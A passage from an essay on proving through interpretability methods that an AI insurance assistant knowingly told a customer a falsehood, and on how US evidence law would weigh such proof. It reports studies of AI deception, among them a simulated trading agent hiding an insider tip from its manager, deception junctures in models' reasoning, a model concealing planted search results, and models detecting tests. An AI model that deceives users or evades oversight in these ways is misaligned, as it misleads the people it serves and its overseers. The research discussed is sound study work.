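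4. Both the change in log odds and the share of answers that flipped. The GPT-2 result sounds quite different as "46.7%" and as "4.2%".

5. For a patch inside an MLP, the effect after removing whatever the MLP's last matrix discards, with the remaining direction scaled back to length 1. In the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues recommend searching, the expert should instead identify which earlier components write the signal and which later ones read it.

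6. The effect with later attention patterns held fixed, and again with later neurons held within their ordinary ranges. A large drop is a reason for suspicion, although genuine signals can also act through attention, and self-repair can distort the result. Whole-state patching is a useful comparison here, since it kept 90% of its effect in the smaller models when Tanyel and Ayvaz fixed attention.

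7. The same search on a copy of the model with random weights, or with random weights in the layer concerned. If it succeeds there too, the score says more about the search than about the assistant.

8. The patch's effect on other conversations, such as questions about fire cover or requests to quote the clause. A patch that really changes "not covered" to "covered" should alter what the assistant says about floods in all of them and leave its answers about fire alone.

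## Can experiments show what happened in one disputed answer?

Suppose the customer's expert has a patch that passes all of these checks on other policies. That is evidence about how the assistant usually produces such answers, but the customer's allegation is about a single "Yes", which the assistant may have produced differently.

When Tiwari and colleagues removed one group of truth-related features from a model, 27% of its answers flipped. If an expert got the same result with the flood assistant, the disputed answer could easily be among the 73% that did not flip.

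Quite different mechanisms could also produce an average like this. The signal might decide the answer in 27% of conversations and have no effect in the rest. Or it might raise the log odds of "Yes" by 1 in every conversation. But if the assistant always gives the likelier answer, removing the signal would then flip only the answers for which those log odds had been between 0 and 1.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses "type causality" for general statements such as "smoking causes lung cancer", and "actual causality" for questions about particular events, such as whether David's 30 years of smoking caused his cancer. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, draw a similar distinction for research on language models. Interventions over a set of prompts show whether changing a signal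 changes the output on average. Establishing whether the change would have altered the output for one given prompt requires stronger evidence. They examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that readers could take about half the claims to be stronger than the method supports.

### Rerunning the disputed conversation

An expert can rerun the flood conversation with the truth signal changed, although nobody can rerun David's life without cigarettes. If the insurer has kept the model and the full text, the activations just before the reply will be the same as in the original conversation, apart from tiny numerical differences. The expert can remove or patch the truth signal at that point and calculate the new probability of "Yes" from the logits. This measures the signal's effect in the disputed conversation, not an average over many customers.

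The remaining difficulty is that the assistant samples its words. Suppose the chance of "Yes" was 73%, and removing the signal lowers it to 27%. Would the assistant have said "No" to this customer? Out of 100 runs, about 73 would end in "Yes" with the signal and 27 without it. Even if those 27 would all have ended in "Yes" with the signal too, the removal changed 46 of the 73, or 63%. At the other extreme, it changed all 73. In general, if the chance of the answer is p with the signal and a smaller q without it, the chance that removing the signal would have changed an answer already given is

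at least (p − q)/p and at most (1 − q)/p, up to a limit of 100%

| Chance of "Yes" with the signal | Chance of "Yes" without it | Chance that this "Yes" would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2% | 98–99% |
| 73% | 27% | 63–100% |
| 90% | 88% | 2–13% |

To narrow the range, the expert has to specify how the sampler uses its randomness. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, point out that a rerun draws fresh randomness, so it doesn't reveal what the original answer would have been if the model had been altered. They treat sampling as adding a random number to each token's logit and choosing the token with the highest total. They infer which random numbers could have produced the original answer, then reuse those numbers with the altered logits.

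In the 73% example, this method gives a 63% chance that the "Yes" would have changed, the lowest value in the range, because it favours the word the model originally produced. According to *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025), that word always becomes more likely than it would be in a fresh sample. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) says the word changes only if its odds fall relative to the alternatives.

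Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that other assumptions about the randomness fit the same probabilities but give different results. An insurer that had logged the sampler's random seed could settle the matter by rerunning the sampler with that seed. But the result would partly depend on an arbitrary detail of the software, so the range in the table is a better guide to what the signal did.

Keeping the randomness fixed still helps reveal side effects, because any other change in the reply must then come from the intervention. Ravfogel and colleagues did this with GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b and found that interventions aimed at gender also changed unrelated completions.

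### When a backup would have given the same answer

Removing a signal and rerunning the conversation applies lawyers' but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Halpern illustrates the test's best-known failure with two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. The bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, so her throw fails the but-for test even though it broke the bottle.

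Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition that handles this case. In Halpern's 2015 version, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if both happened and changing the event would have prevented the outcome, with some other facts held as they actually were. The cause must also include nothing unnecessary. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw was a cause. Billy's throw was not a cause, because no fact we could hold fixed would make the outcome depend on it.

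Language models can have the same structure. Suppose one component of the assistant responds to the exclusion by producing a false "Yes", and a later component, a habit of agreeing, produces "Yes" only when the earlier one is inactive. If the expert removes the earlier component, the "Yes" remains because the later one then produces it. If the expert also keeps the later component inactive, as it was in the original answer, the "Yes" disappears.

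In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to GPT-2 as it completed sentences with the correct one of two names. Ordinary patching gave an effect of 0.14 for the heads that mainly pick the name and 0.74 for their backups. They then averaged over many experiments that patched heads in groups and held some later heads at their ordinary values. This gave 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups, so ordinary patching had ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

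Pinning can also make a signal look more important than it was. Suppose the truth signal raises the log odds of "Yes" by 3, a later counterweight that responds to the same signal lowers them by 3, and everything else contributes 1. Removing the signal also removes the counterweight, so the log odds stay at 1. But if the expert pins the counterweight at −3, removing the signal lowers the log odds to −2 and makes "No" the more likely answer. Under Halpern's definition, the signal is therefore a cause of the "Yes", even though its two effects cancelled out.

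In a similar case that Halpern discusses, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. If we hold the poison fixed, the antidote caused the person to survive, which seems wrong because there would have been no danger without it. Halpern suggests also considering which alternatives are normal. For the flood assistant, the expert would have to determine whether each later component is a backup or a counterweight before deciding what to hold fixed.

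Two components might also both push towards "Yes" when either would be enough. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warns that the usual interventions systematically miss such causes. The expert would have to remove both components at once to detect their effect. Halpern's definition treats the pair as the cause and each component as part of it.

A graded measure might describe such cases better. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes a measure of responsibility equal to 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the event. In an 11–0 vote, five other people must switch before any one voter is decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the expert had to disable two other components before the "Yes" depended on the truth signal, the signal's responsibility would be 1/3. But this number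 depends on how the expert divides the network into components.

### What would have replaced the signal?

The expert also has to choose what to replace the signal with. Suppose the assistant truthfully answers "Yes" when a policy covers floods, but conceals the exclusion when a policy doesn't, to keep customers from cancelling. Three changes to the disputed run could then produce three different replies.

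| Change to the disputed run | Reply |
|---|---|
| Truth signal changed to "covered" | "Yes" |
| Truth signal changed to its value for a policy that never mentions floods | "Your policy doesn't mention floods" |
| Truth signal left alone, concealment switched off | "No" |

The signal seems to have made no difference to the answer if the expert changes it to "covered", but it seems to have been essential if the expert makes it neutral.

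Mueller describes a case with the same structure. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Similarly, the "Yes" depends on the concealment, and the concealment depends on the exclusion, but the AI would also have answered "Yes" if the policy had covered floods. An expert therefore can't prove that the exclusion caused the "Yes" by proving each link separately.

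Halpern accepts that whether A caused B can depend on how we model the situation, and that there may be no single right model. He considers this an advantage because people can then argue about which model describes the world better. In the flood case, both experts should at least name their alternative before running the experiment. Switching off the concealment seems closest to the customer's allegation, because it tests whether the assistant would otherwise have told her the truth.

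### Four ways to misread a false answer

Even a causal result about the "Yes" may not show that the assistant was trying to deceive anyone. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program that tosses two coins. One determines whether it announces that it will trade on insider information, and the other determines whether it announces that it will admit this. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and that it won't admit it. That output looks deceitful even though nothing in the program connects the two choices.

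Shkolnikov identifies four mistakes that researchers can make about language models, each with its own test.

| What researchers see | What they mistake it for | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A later report of a choice | A commitment the model had already made (deferred commitment) | Check whether anything in the earlier text fixed the choice |
| A false answer produced by sampling | A preference for that answer (selection misattribution) | Compare the probabilities of the true and false answers before sampling |
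| A preference for a false answer | A preference for misleading someone (utility misattribution) | Change whether the falsehood would mislead the listener or bring a benefit |
| A misleading strategy | A strategy the model came up with itself (emergence misattribution) | Compare prompts with and without the strategy |

He ran experiments on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In a guessing game, he showed them ten numbered options, told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE", and later asked which they had chosen. Their answers ranged over all ten options. The text before the question was identical every time, so the model's state was too, and it couldn't have held a different secret choice in each run. When the instructions stated that the secret choice was number 8, the models assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%.

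If the customer later asks the assistant whether it meant to mislead her, a confession would therefore be weak evidence, because the model may be inventing an explanation that fits its earlier answer. She has better evidence about the exclusion itself, which was in the text from the start, like the stated choice of number 8.

Shkolnikov studied sampling by giving the models a 20-line equipment log and asking questions such as whether it recorded more than five warnings. The sampling settings allowed a false answer in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one sampled answer in five was false, including some where the model gave the true answer a higher probability.

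Shkolnikov treats the more probable answer as the model's preference. This rule separates an assistant with a 49% chance of giving a false "Yes" from one with a 51% chance, even though the two would mislead almost the same number of customers. The expert should therefore report the probability itself.

The stock-trading experiments tested whether models favour a falsehood because it will mislead someone. The model plays Alpha, an automated trader that has bought shares after a confidential tip about a merger. Alpha's manager, Amy, then asks whether it received any non-public information before the announcement. Shkolnikov measured how strongly the model favoured the concealing answer over the truthful one. Even when concealment brought no gain, this preference was stronger if Amy did not know about the tip than if she did, by 33 percentage points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen.

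This is some evidence that the chance to mislead Amy mattered, but the effect depended heavily on how the questions were worded. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively framed questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively framed ones. The prompt in which Amy knows about the tip also repeats that Alpha had heard about the merger before it was public, and this repetition alone might make a truthful answer more likely. A follow-up experiment on what Amy believed was inconclusive.

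Shkolnikov couldn't establish whether the payoff mattered, because the models failed checks of whether they had understood the payoff rules. In an exploratory comparison using positively framed questions, telling Alpha to maximise returns increased concealment by 12 points for Gemma and 9 for Qwen when concealment protected Alpha's gains. The same instruction increased concealment by 3 points for Gemma and 4 for Qwen when concealment would forfeit those gains, which is hard to explain as pursuit of profit.

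In the flood case, an expert could add a line to the conversation saying that the customer has already read the exclusion. If this makes "Yes" less likely, the assistant may have been responding to the chance to mislead her. As a control, the expert should also repeat the exclusion without saying that she has read it.

In his last comparison, Shkolnikov tested the effect of giving the models an explicit strategy for concealment. One prompt gave Alpha a goal and a reason to hide the tip, while another also told it to describe the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding this tactic raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. A goal and a motive alone therefore didn't have the same effect as an explicit strategy in these models, although he notes that models might still work out strategies themselves or have learned them in training. He hadn't preregistered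 this experiment, meaning that he hadn't formally committed to its hypotheses and analysis in advance.

For the customer, where the strategy came from matters more to who is to blame than to whether the falsehood was told knowingly. The press officer's employer gave him the statement, but he still knew it was false.

### Finding the sentence where deception becomes likely

Some assistants write out their reasoning before they reply, which gives an expert more to test. *The Point of No Return* used this reasoning to find where models commit to deceiving. The study placed four models in five situations where deception could benefit them, without telling them to deceive. The situations included a bluffing card game and a used-car sale in which the seller knows about hidden defects.

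The researchers cut a model's reasoning off after a sentence, had the model continue from there 50 times, and counted how many continuations ended in deception. They repeated this at other sentences. If 20% of continuations starting just before a sentence are deceptive, and 60% of those starting just after it are, that sentence raised the chance of deception by 40 percentage points. The researchers call any rise of more than 30 points a commitment juncture. With 50 continuations at each place, the standard error of the difference is at most about 10 points, so chance alone would rarely produce a rise that large.

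Unlike most of the methods above, this one produces a result for a single piece of reasoning. But many deceptive answers had no clear turning point, or "commitment juncture". The share that had one ranged from 16.0% for GPT-OSS-20B to 58.2% for a small Qwen model. On average, the first juncture came between 57% and 67% of the way through the reasoning.

"Commitment" here means a change in the odds of what the model will do next, which need not be a decision to deceive. For each situation, the study kept one honest and one deceptive run that started from the same text, so sampling first made them diverge. The labels were also based on what the model did, regardless of its intent. In a game where the model guides someone through a maze, any move off the shortest paths counted as deceptive, even if it was a mistake.

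The researchers next tested whether a small set of attention heads contributed to the deceptive sentence at the juncture. They copied those heads' activations from an honest continuation of the same text into the deceptive run. In the card game, which they had used to choose the heads, this lowered the average probability of the deceptive sentence's tokens by 45.5–75.4%, depending on the model. In the other four situations, the probability fell by 30.7–77.3%. Copying activations from unrelated deceptive runs had less effect.

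These figures describe the probability of one exact sentence. Halving the probability of every token in a ten-token sentence makes the whole sentence about a thousand times less likely, but the model could still deceive in different words. Copying activations from a different deceptive continuation of the same text would have shown how much of the effect came from a change of wording, but none of the controls did this.

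Steering gave more direct evidence about behaviour. When the researchers pushed the same heads towards honesty for 50 tokens in the small Qwen model and then let it finish, the share of deceptive outcomes fell from 63.0% to 51.9%. The earlier formula implies that between about 18% and 76% of the outcomes that were deceptive without steering would have been honest with it, but we can't tell from this result which ones.

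If the flood assistant wrote out its reasoning and the insurer kept that record, an expert could use this resampling method on the disputed answer. If the assistant replied directly, "Yes" was its first word, so there is no earlier sentence to test. The expert could still cut the reply after "Yes", have the assistant regenerate the rest many times, and count how often it corrects itself.

### What an expert could now claim

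An expert who has the original model and conversation could support a claim such as "Removing the assistant's signal for the exclusion would have changed this 'Yes' with a probability of at least 63%." The expert would calculate that figure from the disputed conversation, but only tests on other policies can show that the signal represents flood cover and that removing it changes the answer through the assistant's ordinary computation.

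If the intervention lowers the chance of "Yes" from 99% to 2%, the expert can reasonably say that the answer depended on the signal. A drop from 90% to 88% suggests it depended on the signal very little, provided the expert has looked for backups and tried other alternatives.

The claim that the assistant said "Yes" to mislead the customer is much harder to support. Shkolnikov had difficulty isolating the effect of a listener's beliefs even on average, and *The Point of No Return* located turning points without establishing intent. The customer would have a stronger case if she alleged only that the assistant represented its answer as false and gave it anyway.

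## Is causal evidence a realistic requirement?

For the experiments on the disputed answer, the customer's expert needs the original model and the full conversation. A real customer may have only a screenshot of the "Yes". If a court or regulator insisted on causal evidence, the outcome would depend largely on who could produce it.

### What the tests need and who has it

A causal test of the flood answer needs the following.

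1. **The model's weights**, with software that can alter activations during a run. Most customers of a commercial model send text and receive text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few tokens. That isn't enough for ablation or patching.
2. **The exact text and settings.** These include the assistant's hidden instructions, the policy, every earlier message, the model version and the settings that control sampling.
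3. **A valid counterfactual**, such as a policy that differs from the customer's only in the flood clause.
4. **Controls**, including random directions, whole-state patching and tests on other policies.
5. **An expert's time** to build all this and interpret the results.

Causal tests need less computing power than one might expect. A transformer performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token it reads, so a model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 trillion operations for a 1,000-token conversation. Patching two positions in each of 32 layers, for 200 pairs of policies, takes 12,800 runs. A graphics processor that sustains 100 trillion operations a second would finish them in about 34 minutes. For a model 100 times as large, the same work would take about 57 processor-hours, or less than $300 at $5 an hour. Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) would cost far more, but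 the expert can do without one. The main expense is probably the expert's time, spent writing the policy pairs, validating the probe and investigating every odd result.

Access is harder to get and depends on the kind of model the insurer uses. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but the developer of a closed model keeps its weights private.

| What the expert needs | Insurer runs an open-weight model | Insurer rents a closed model |
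|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public, unless the insurer trained the model further | Developer only |
| Hidden instructions, policy and logs | Insurer | Insurer, and perhaps the developer |
| Ability to edit the clause and rerun the conversation | Insurer, or anyone it gives the full text and any retrained weights | Insurer, while the developer still offers that version |
| Ability to alter activations | Anyone with the weights | Developer only |

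With a closed model, the insurer has the conversation, the developer has the weights and the customer has neither. US courts can order the insurer to hand over its records and can subpoena a developer that isn't a party to the case. The developer would probably object that its weights are trade secrets. As a sensible compromise, the developer could run the expert's code on its own machines and return only the results, while the other side's expert observes.

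Delay may be a bigger problem than secrecy. Developers retire old models and companies delete old logs, so as soon as the dispute begins, the customer's lawyer should ask both companies to preserve the model version and the conversation.

### What one developer has tested

Developers of closed models have all the access they need, so their practice shows what is feasible. They report many of their tests in system cards, which they publish alongside new models. Anthropic describes an incident quite like the flood answer in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5.

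An early version of the model used a search tool to look up news about interpretability research. An automated auditor, a second AI system testing the model, supplied invented results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team amid a scandal. According to the model's instructions, the user would not see the raw results. The model told the user that the field was "progressing in some interesting ways" and didn't mention the scandal.

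Anthropic examined the reply with an SAE of about 3 million features. A feature related to prompt injection (text planted to hijack a model) became active on the search results, and a feature for ignoring prompt injections became active just before the reply. Features that Anthropic labelled "holding back one's true thoughts" and "fake explanations" were also active. Anthropic concluded that the model had recognised the results as planted and represented its silence about them as concealment or deception.

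Anthropic followed up those feature readings without altering the features. It found the same pattern in other training transcripts. It also had the model continue a document analysing the conversation, and 12 of 30 continuations mentioned that the reply could seem uncooperative or deceptive. The card reports no experiment that switched off the concealment feature to see whether the model would then tell the user about the results. Anthropic is suitably careful, saying only that recognising the planted text "may have been informing" the model's decision.

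The card also shows why it is risky to rely on such readings. A feature for fraud or deception activated when users asked the model to play a human character, even in a benign exercise. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model regarded the roleplay as deceptive. An insurance assistant that answers under a human name might activate a similar feature while telling customers the truth.

Anthropic did intervene on another signal, the model's representation of being tested. It steered against several directions for this signal in the middle layer, at a strength of 0.25 times the average activation length. This was roughly the highest strength that kept strange outputs negligible. As a control, it steered against random SAE features.

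In one of these experiments, a developer instructed the model to subtly mislead a user when this would probably harm the user. Steering against several of the directions made the model worse at resisting. Typically it failed to disclose the instructions but still gave no harmful advice. However, steering against some directions made the model behave better, and steering with random features sometimes had effects of similar size. Anthropic concluded that awareness of being tested was unlikely to have a severe effect on these results. On a blackmail test, some of the interventions slightly increased bad behaviour, but the random ones did not.

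Anthropic has continued this kind of work. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 calls interpretability methods "practical tools for investigating model behavior". The summary *Section 4b* reports that an automated system monitored features for deception and other concepts in training transcripts from a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Another summary, *White-Box Interpretability*, reports that steering this model towards positive emotions increased its destructive actions, while steering it towards negative emotions reduced them.

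A developer can run controlled interventions on a leading model while preparing it for release. But these interventions tested whether the model's awareness of being tested, or something like emotion, changed its behaviour on average. None tested whether a signal for "this answer is false" affected a particular answer.

Such tests would be useful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When it judges the harm to be low, it is more likely than they are to follow instructions to assert something it knows to be false. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of this model in-house but also used some outside testers.

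### What US courts require of experts

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in US federal courts. The side that calls an expert must show that it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. Rulemakers added the "more likely than not" standard in 2023. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) explains that many courts had been admitting doubtful testimony and treating its reliability as a question of how much weight to give it.

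In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed four factors that help judges to assess a method:

- whether anyone can test it, or has tested it
- whether it has been through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate, and the standards that control its use
- whether the relevant scientific field generally accepts it

None of these requires an intervention. Courts routinely admit DNA matches, for example, even though matching DNA doesn't involve changing it and observing the result.

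The expert has to show that the method supports the particular claim. To claim that a probe could decode the exclusion just before the answer, the expert needs good results on policies the probe hasn't seen. Claiming that the exclusion influenced the answer requires more evidence, because specialists such as Sharkey and colleagues recommend interventions to confirm what a model uses. An expert who made this second claim from a probe alone would struggle to show general acceptance. Existing law could therefore require causal evidence in some cases without a special rule for AI.

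### The brain scan in *United States v. Semrau*

American courts have already considered a machine meant to detect lies from brain activity. Lorne Semrau owned two companies that provided psychiatric care in nursing homes. Prosecutors charged him with fraud for billing government health programmes under a code that paid more than the one his doctors had recorded. To support his claim of good faith, he offered the results of brain scans by Steven Laken, whose company sold lie detection.

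Laken used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Like a probe, fMRI measures a state without changing it. Laken first scanned Semrau about the billing codes and found him "not deceptive". In a second scan, about separate charges for a medical test, he found him "being deceptive". Laken attributed the second result to fatigue, scanned him again about the same charges, and found him "not deceptive".

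The trial court excluded the scans, and the Sixth Circuit upheld that decision in *United States v. Lorne Semrau* (2012). Laken reported accuracy of 86–97% in laboratory studies, although a later study of his had produced 71%. The volunteers in such studies typically pretended to steal a ring or a watch, and nobody knew the error rate for people facing real charges. The court doubted that anyone could measure it, because in a real case often only the accused knows whether he is lying.

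Laken had also departed from his own studies. Semrau was 63, while the volunteers were between 18 and 50. Laken used a third scan to settle a disagreement between the first two, which none of the studies appeared to do. The results covered all of Semrau's answers on a subject together, and Laken admitted that Semrau could have lied on some of the most important questions and still passed.

The court gave separate reasons under Rule 403, which lets judges exclude evidence that is more misleading than useful. Semrau risked nothing by taking the test, because he had not told the prosecution about it and could have kept the results to himself if he had failed.

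The Sixth Circuit wanted known error rates, a consistent procedure, a chance for the other side to take part, and a result about the statements that mattered. It did not fault Laken for failing to show that the brain activity caused the answers.

A probe on the flood assistant could do better than the scan on some of these points. It can read one answer as the model produces it, whereas Laken scanned Semrau years after the billing. Both sides' experts can also run the same probe on the same conversation. But most lie probes have the same problem with error rates, because many of their test cases are lies that researchers told a model to produce, like the pretend thefts. In a real dispute, the policy shows that the answer was false, but not whether the model took in the clause. An expert who tries several probes and reports the one that reads "not covered" would repeat Laken's mistake with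 the third scan.

The ruling was about the science of its time. Stanford Law School's *Hot News! 6th Circuit Affirms in US v. Semrau* (2012) called it the right decision "at least based on what we know now". In *Brain Scans as Evidence* (2011), Shen and Jones expected that brain scans might one day become admissible in new settings, but their answer for lie detection was "not yet".

### The stalled rule on AI evidence

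The federal judiciary has considered a rule for AI evidence, proposed Rule 707, which would apply the standards of Rule 702 to AI output that a party presents without an expert. It was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026. In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules revised the draft but decided not to move it forward. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee above it also decided in June to take no action.

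Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* mentions a symposium planned for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules.

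The delay makes little difference to a customer who calls an expert, because Rule 702 already applies to experts who rely on AI. But the draft's explanatory note is a useful guide to what judges might ask about a probe. Under the note, judges would consider whether anyone has validated the tool in similar circumstances, whether others can reproduce its output, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to it. If nobody can explain how a tool reached its result, the judge should usually exclude it. But an expert could overcome that problem by explaining how the tool was trained and presenting validation studies with a low error rate.

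An expert can write out a linear probe's arithmetic in one line. The validation studies would be the hard part, because most tests of lie probes don't include honest mistakes.

### Whether it can happen and whether it did

US courts have long judged causation in individual cases, particularly when people blame an illness on a drug or chemical. They usually separate general causation (whether the substance can cause the illness) from specific causation (whether it caused the plaintiff's illness). A plaintiff generally has to prove both.

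Proving specific causation is difficult because nobody can rerun the patient's life without the exposure. Some courts therefore accept evidence that the exposure more than doubled the risk. When the *Daubert* case returned to the Ninth Circuit in 1995, the court applied this test to Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness that the plaintiffs blamed for birth defects. The reasoning is as follows. If p is the risk with the exposure and q is the risk without it, then

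share of cases above the usual rate = (p − q)/p

If 3 in 1,000 people with the exposure fall ill and 1 in 1,000 without it do, the exposure accounts for two-thirds of the illnesses in the exposed group. If it exactly doubles the risk, it accounts for half of them, and if it more than doubles the risk, it accounts for most of them.

The same formula gives the minimum probability that removing a truth signal would have changed an answer already given. The earlier drop from 73% to 27% would pass the doubling test. A drop from 60% to 40% would fail, because the minimum is only 33%. The true probability could be higher, so failing the test doesn't show that the signal made no difference.

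For the flood assistant, experiments on other policies provide evidence of general causation, and rerunning the disputed conversation with the signal changed is relevant to specific causation.

Courts require specific causation in illness cases because a company should pay only for the harm its product caused. The closest equivalent for the customer is whether the false answer caused her loss, for instance because she would otherwise have bought flood insurance. Whether the assistant's knowledge caused its answer is a different question, and an assistant's falsehood doesn't clearly need that causal link to count as knowing. The illness cases show how to prove causation in an individual case, but they give no reason to require proof that the assistant's knowledge caused its answer.

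### The case for requiring interventions

Even so, there are good reasons to insist on interventions before concluding that an AI knowingly asserted a falsehood. Probes can look excellent and still fail systematically, as some of Jayabahu's did, and a jury would probably trust whichever probe it was shown. In *Semrau*, the Sixth Circuit quoted a Supreme Court warning that the "aura of infallibility" around lie detectors can lead jurors to stop judging credibility for themselves.

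Interventions can also distinguish between explanations that a probe can't, such as a lie that depends on the truth and a scripted line. A firm requirement would give companies a reason to keep old models and build tools to test them.

Interventions can mislead, as probes can, and in ways that are harder for a judge to notice. A learned patch can change a model's answer by a route the model never uses on its own. If courts required causal evidence without also requiring checks on the interventions, they might end up trusting patches too much instead of probes.

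### Probes as one item among several

Under US law, evidence is relevant if it makes an important fact somewhat more or less likely, even if it doesn't prove the case alone. On this view, a probe reading should count for as much as its error rates justify.

For example, suppose a judge thinks a knowing falsehood and an honest misreading are equally likely. The probe reads "not covered" in 80% of knowing falsehoods and 10% of honest misreadings. After seeing that reading, the judge should put the probability of a knowing falsehood at 89%. If the probe instead gives that reading in 50% of honest misreadings, the probability rises only to 62%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how often the probe gives the same reading when a model makes an honest mistake.

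This arithmetic is easy to get wrong. Laken wrote in his report that when someone says he is telling the truth, a "deceptive" result has only a 6% chance of being correct. The figure came from a study in which the test had cleared 6% of truthful people, and a statistician testified that the conclusion didn't follow. If the test had also flagged every liar, and half of the people tested were liars, 52% of those it flagged would have been lying.

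The judge also can't simply multiply the effects of several findings. If the assistant quotes the exclusion correctly on a rerun and a probe reads "not covered", both results may reflect the same fact, that the model can read the policy.

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) defend a similar position on approving AI systems for use in areas such as medicine and credit. They accept that evidence about a model's internal workings is valuable but consider it a fallacy to make that evidence the deciding condition. Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how surgeons think, relying instead on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw permission.

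Konrad and colleagues would combine internal evidence with behavioural tests, independent review, and advice from experts and affected people. They also list six conditions that must all be met for approval, including monitoring, a named responsible party and a way for people to appeal. Explaining the model's internal workings isn't one of them. Two of the co-authors, Tanyel and Ayvaz, are familiar with causal methods, having also compared learned patches with whole-state patching.

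Their argument is about permission to use a system, not blame for a past answer. A hospital can approve a surgeon without knowing her thoughts, but a court deciding whether she lied to a patient must find out what she knew. Their argument still supports using several kinds of evidence, because courts usually establish what someone knew without looking inside that person's head.

### Relying on behaviour and written reasoning

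A more sceptical position is that the main evidence should be what the assistant does and writes. If a probe signals deception but the model's behaviour looks ordinary, a judge has to trust the expert, the probe and a long statistical argument. A transcript in which the assistant quotes the exclusion and then denies it requires much less trust. Officials deciding whether to withdraw a model face the same problem, and they might not act on internal evidence alone even if it is sound.

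On this view, internal methods are still useful for finding prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and for deciding between explanations of observed behaviour.

Semrau's conviction shows that ordinary evidence can establish intent. In July 2003, a government programme cut what it paid in Mississippi for the code his doctors had been using, from $37 to $23. Twenty days later, his company began billing under a code that paid $45. He told his staff to bill all such services under that code, whatever code the doctors had recorded. The practice stopped four days after he received a grand jury subpoena. The Sixth Circuit held that a jury could infer his intent from this pattern. The customer might find a similar pattern if, for example, the assistant misdescribed policies mainly to people who had mentioned cancelling.

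Behavioural tests can also be causal, since editing the clause and rerunning the conversation is an intervention on the input.

Written reasoning is less dependable. Konrad and colleagues cite research in which reasoning models often failed to mention hints they had used. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was among the best of the models it had tested at controlling what they write in their reasoning. A written plan to mislead the customer would be strong evidence against the assistant, but finding no such plan would be only weak evidence in its favour.

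Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Konrad and colleagues cite a study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for humans. Asking new follow-up questions carries this risk, but an exact rerun of the flood conversation avoids it because the model receives the same text as before.

Internal evidence seems capable of persuading people. Doctors sometimes treat patients who have no visible symptoms because a recording of their brain activity is abnormal. They trust such recordings because earlier ones predicted illness. People could come to trust a probe in the same way if its readings repeatedly predicted falsehoods that investigators later confirmed by other means.

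### Scripted lies and locked models

If the rule required proof that the truth signal shaped the disputed answer, it would clear the scripted liar, because changing the signal wouldn't change the script. Like the press officer, the assistant would have given an answer that it represented as false, but the rule would excuse it because its falsehoods were automatic. This seems a decisive objection to that version of the rule.

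The scripted assistant example doesn't count against every causal requirement, though. An expert could instead have to show that the assistant uses the same signal elsewhere, for instance when it corrects itself or quotes the clause. The expert might be able to show this for the scripted assistant, because its script controls only how its replies open.

The other serious objection is that a strict rule would reward secrecy. A developer could protect itself by keeping its weights private, since publishing them would give customers the means to prove a case against it. An insurer could protect itself by keeping no logs. A company that tests privately and publishes only the favourable results has the same advantage Semrau had with his scans.

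Courts have partial remedies. Under Rule 37 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if a party destroys electronic records to keep them from its opponent, the court may presume they were unfavourable. But that doesn't cover a log the insurer deleted on an ordinary schedule before anyone expected a dispute. It would also be unfair to presume that evidence was unfavourable to the insurer because a separate company refused to share its weights. A better response to a refusal would be to let the customer rely on the evidence she can get, such as reruns the court orders the insurer to perform.

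Supporters of a strict rule can reply that accepting weaker evidence would mean punishing honest errors. This is a real danger, because language models often misread documents, and a flawed probe could make any of those mistakes look like a lie. Developers might then make their assistants refuse all questions about cover, which would leave customers worse off.

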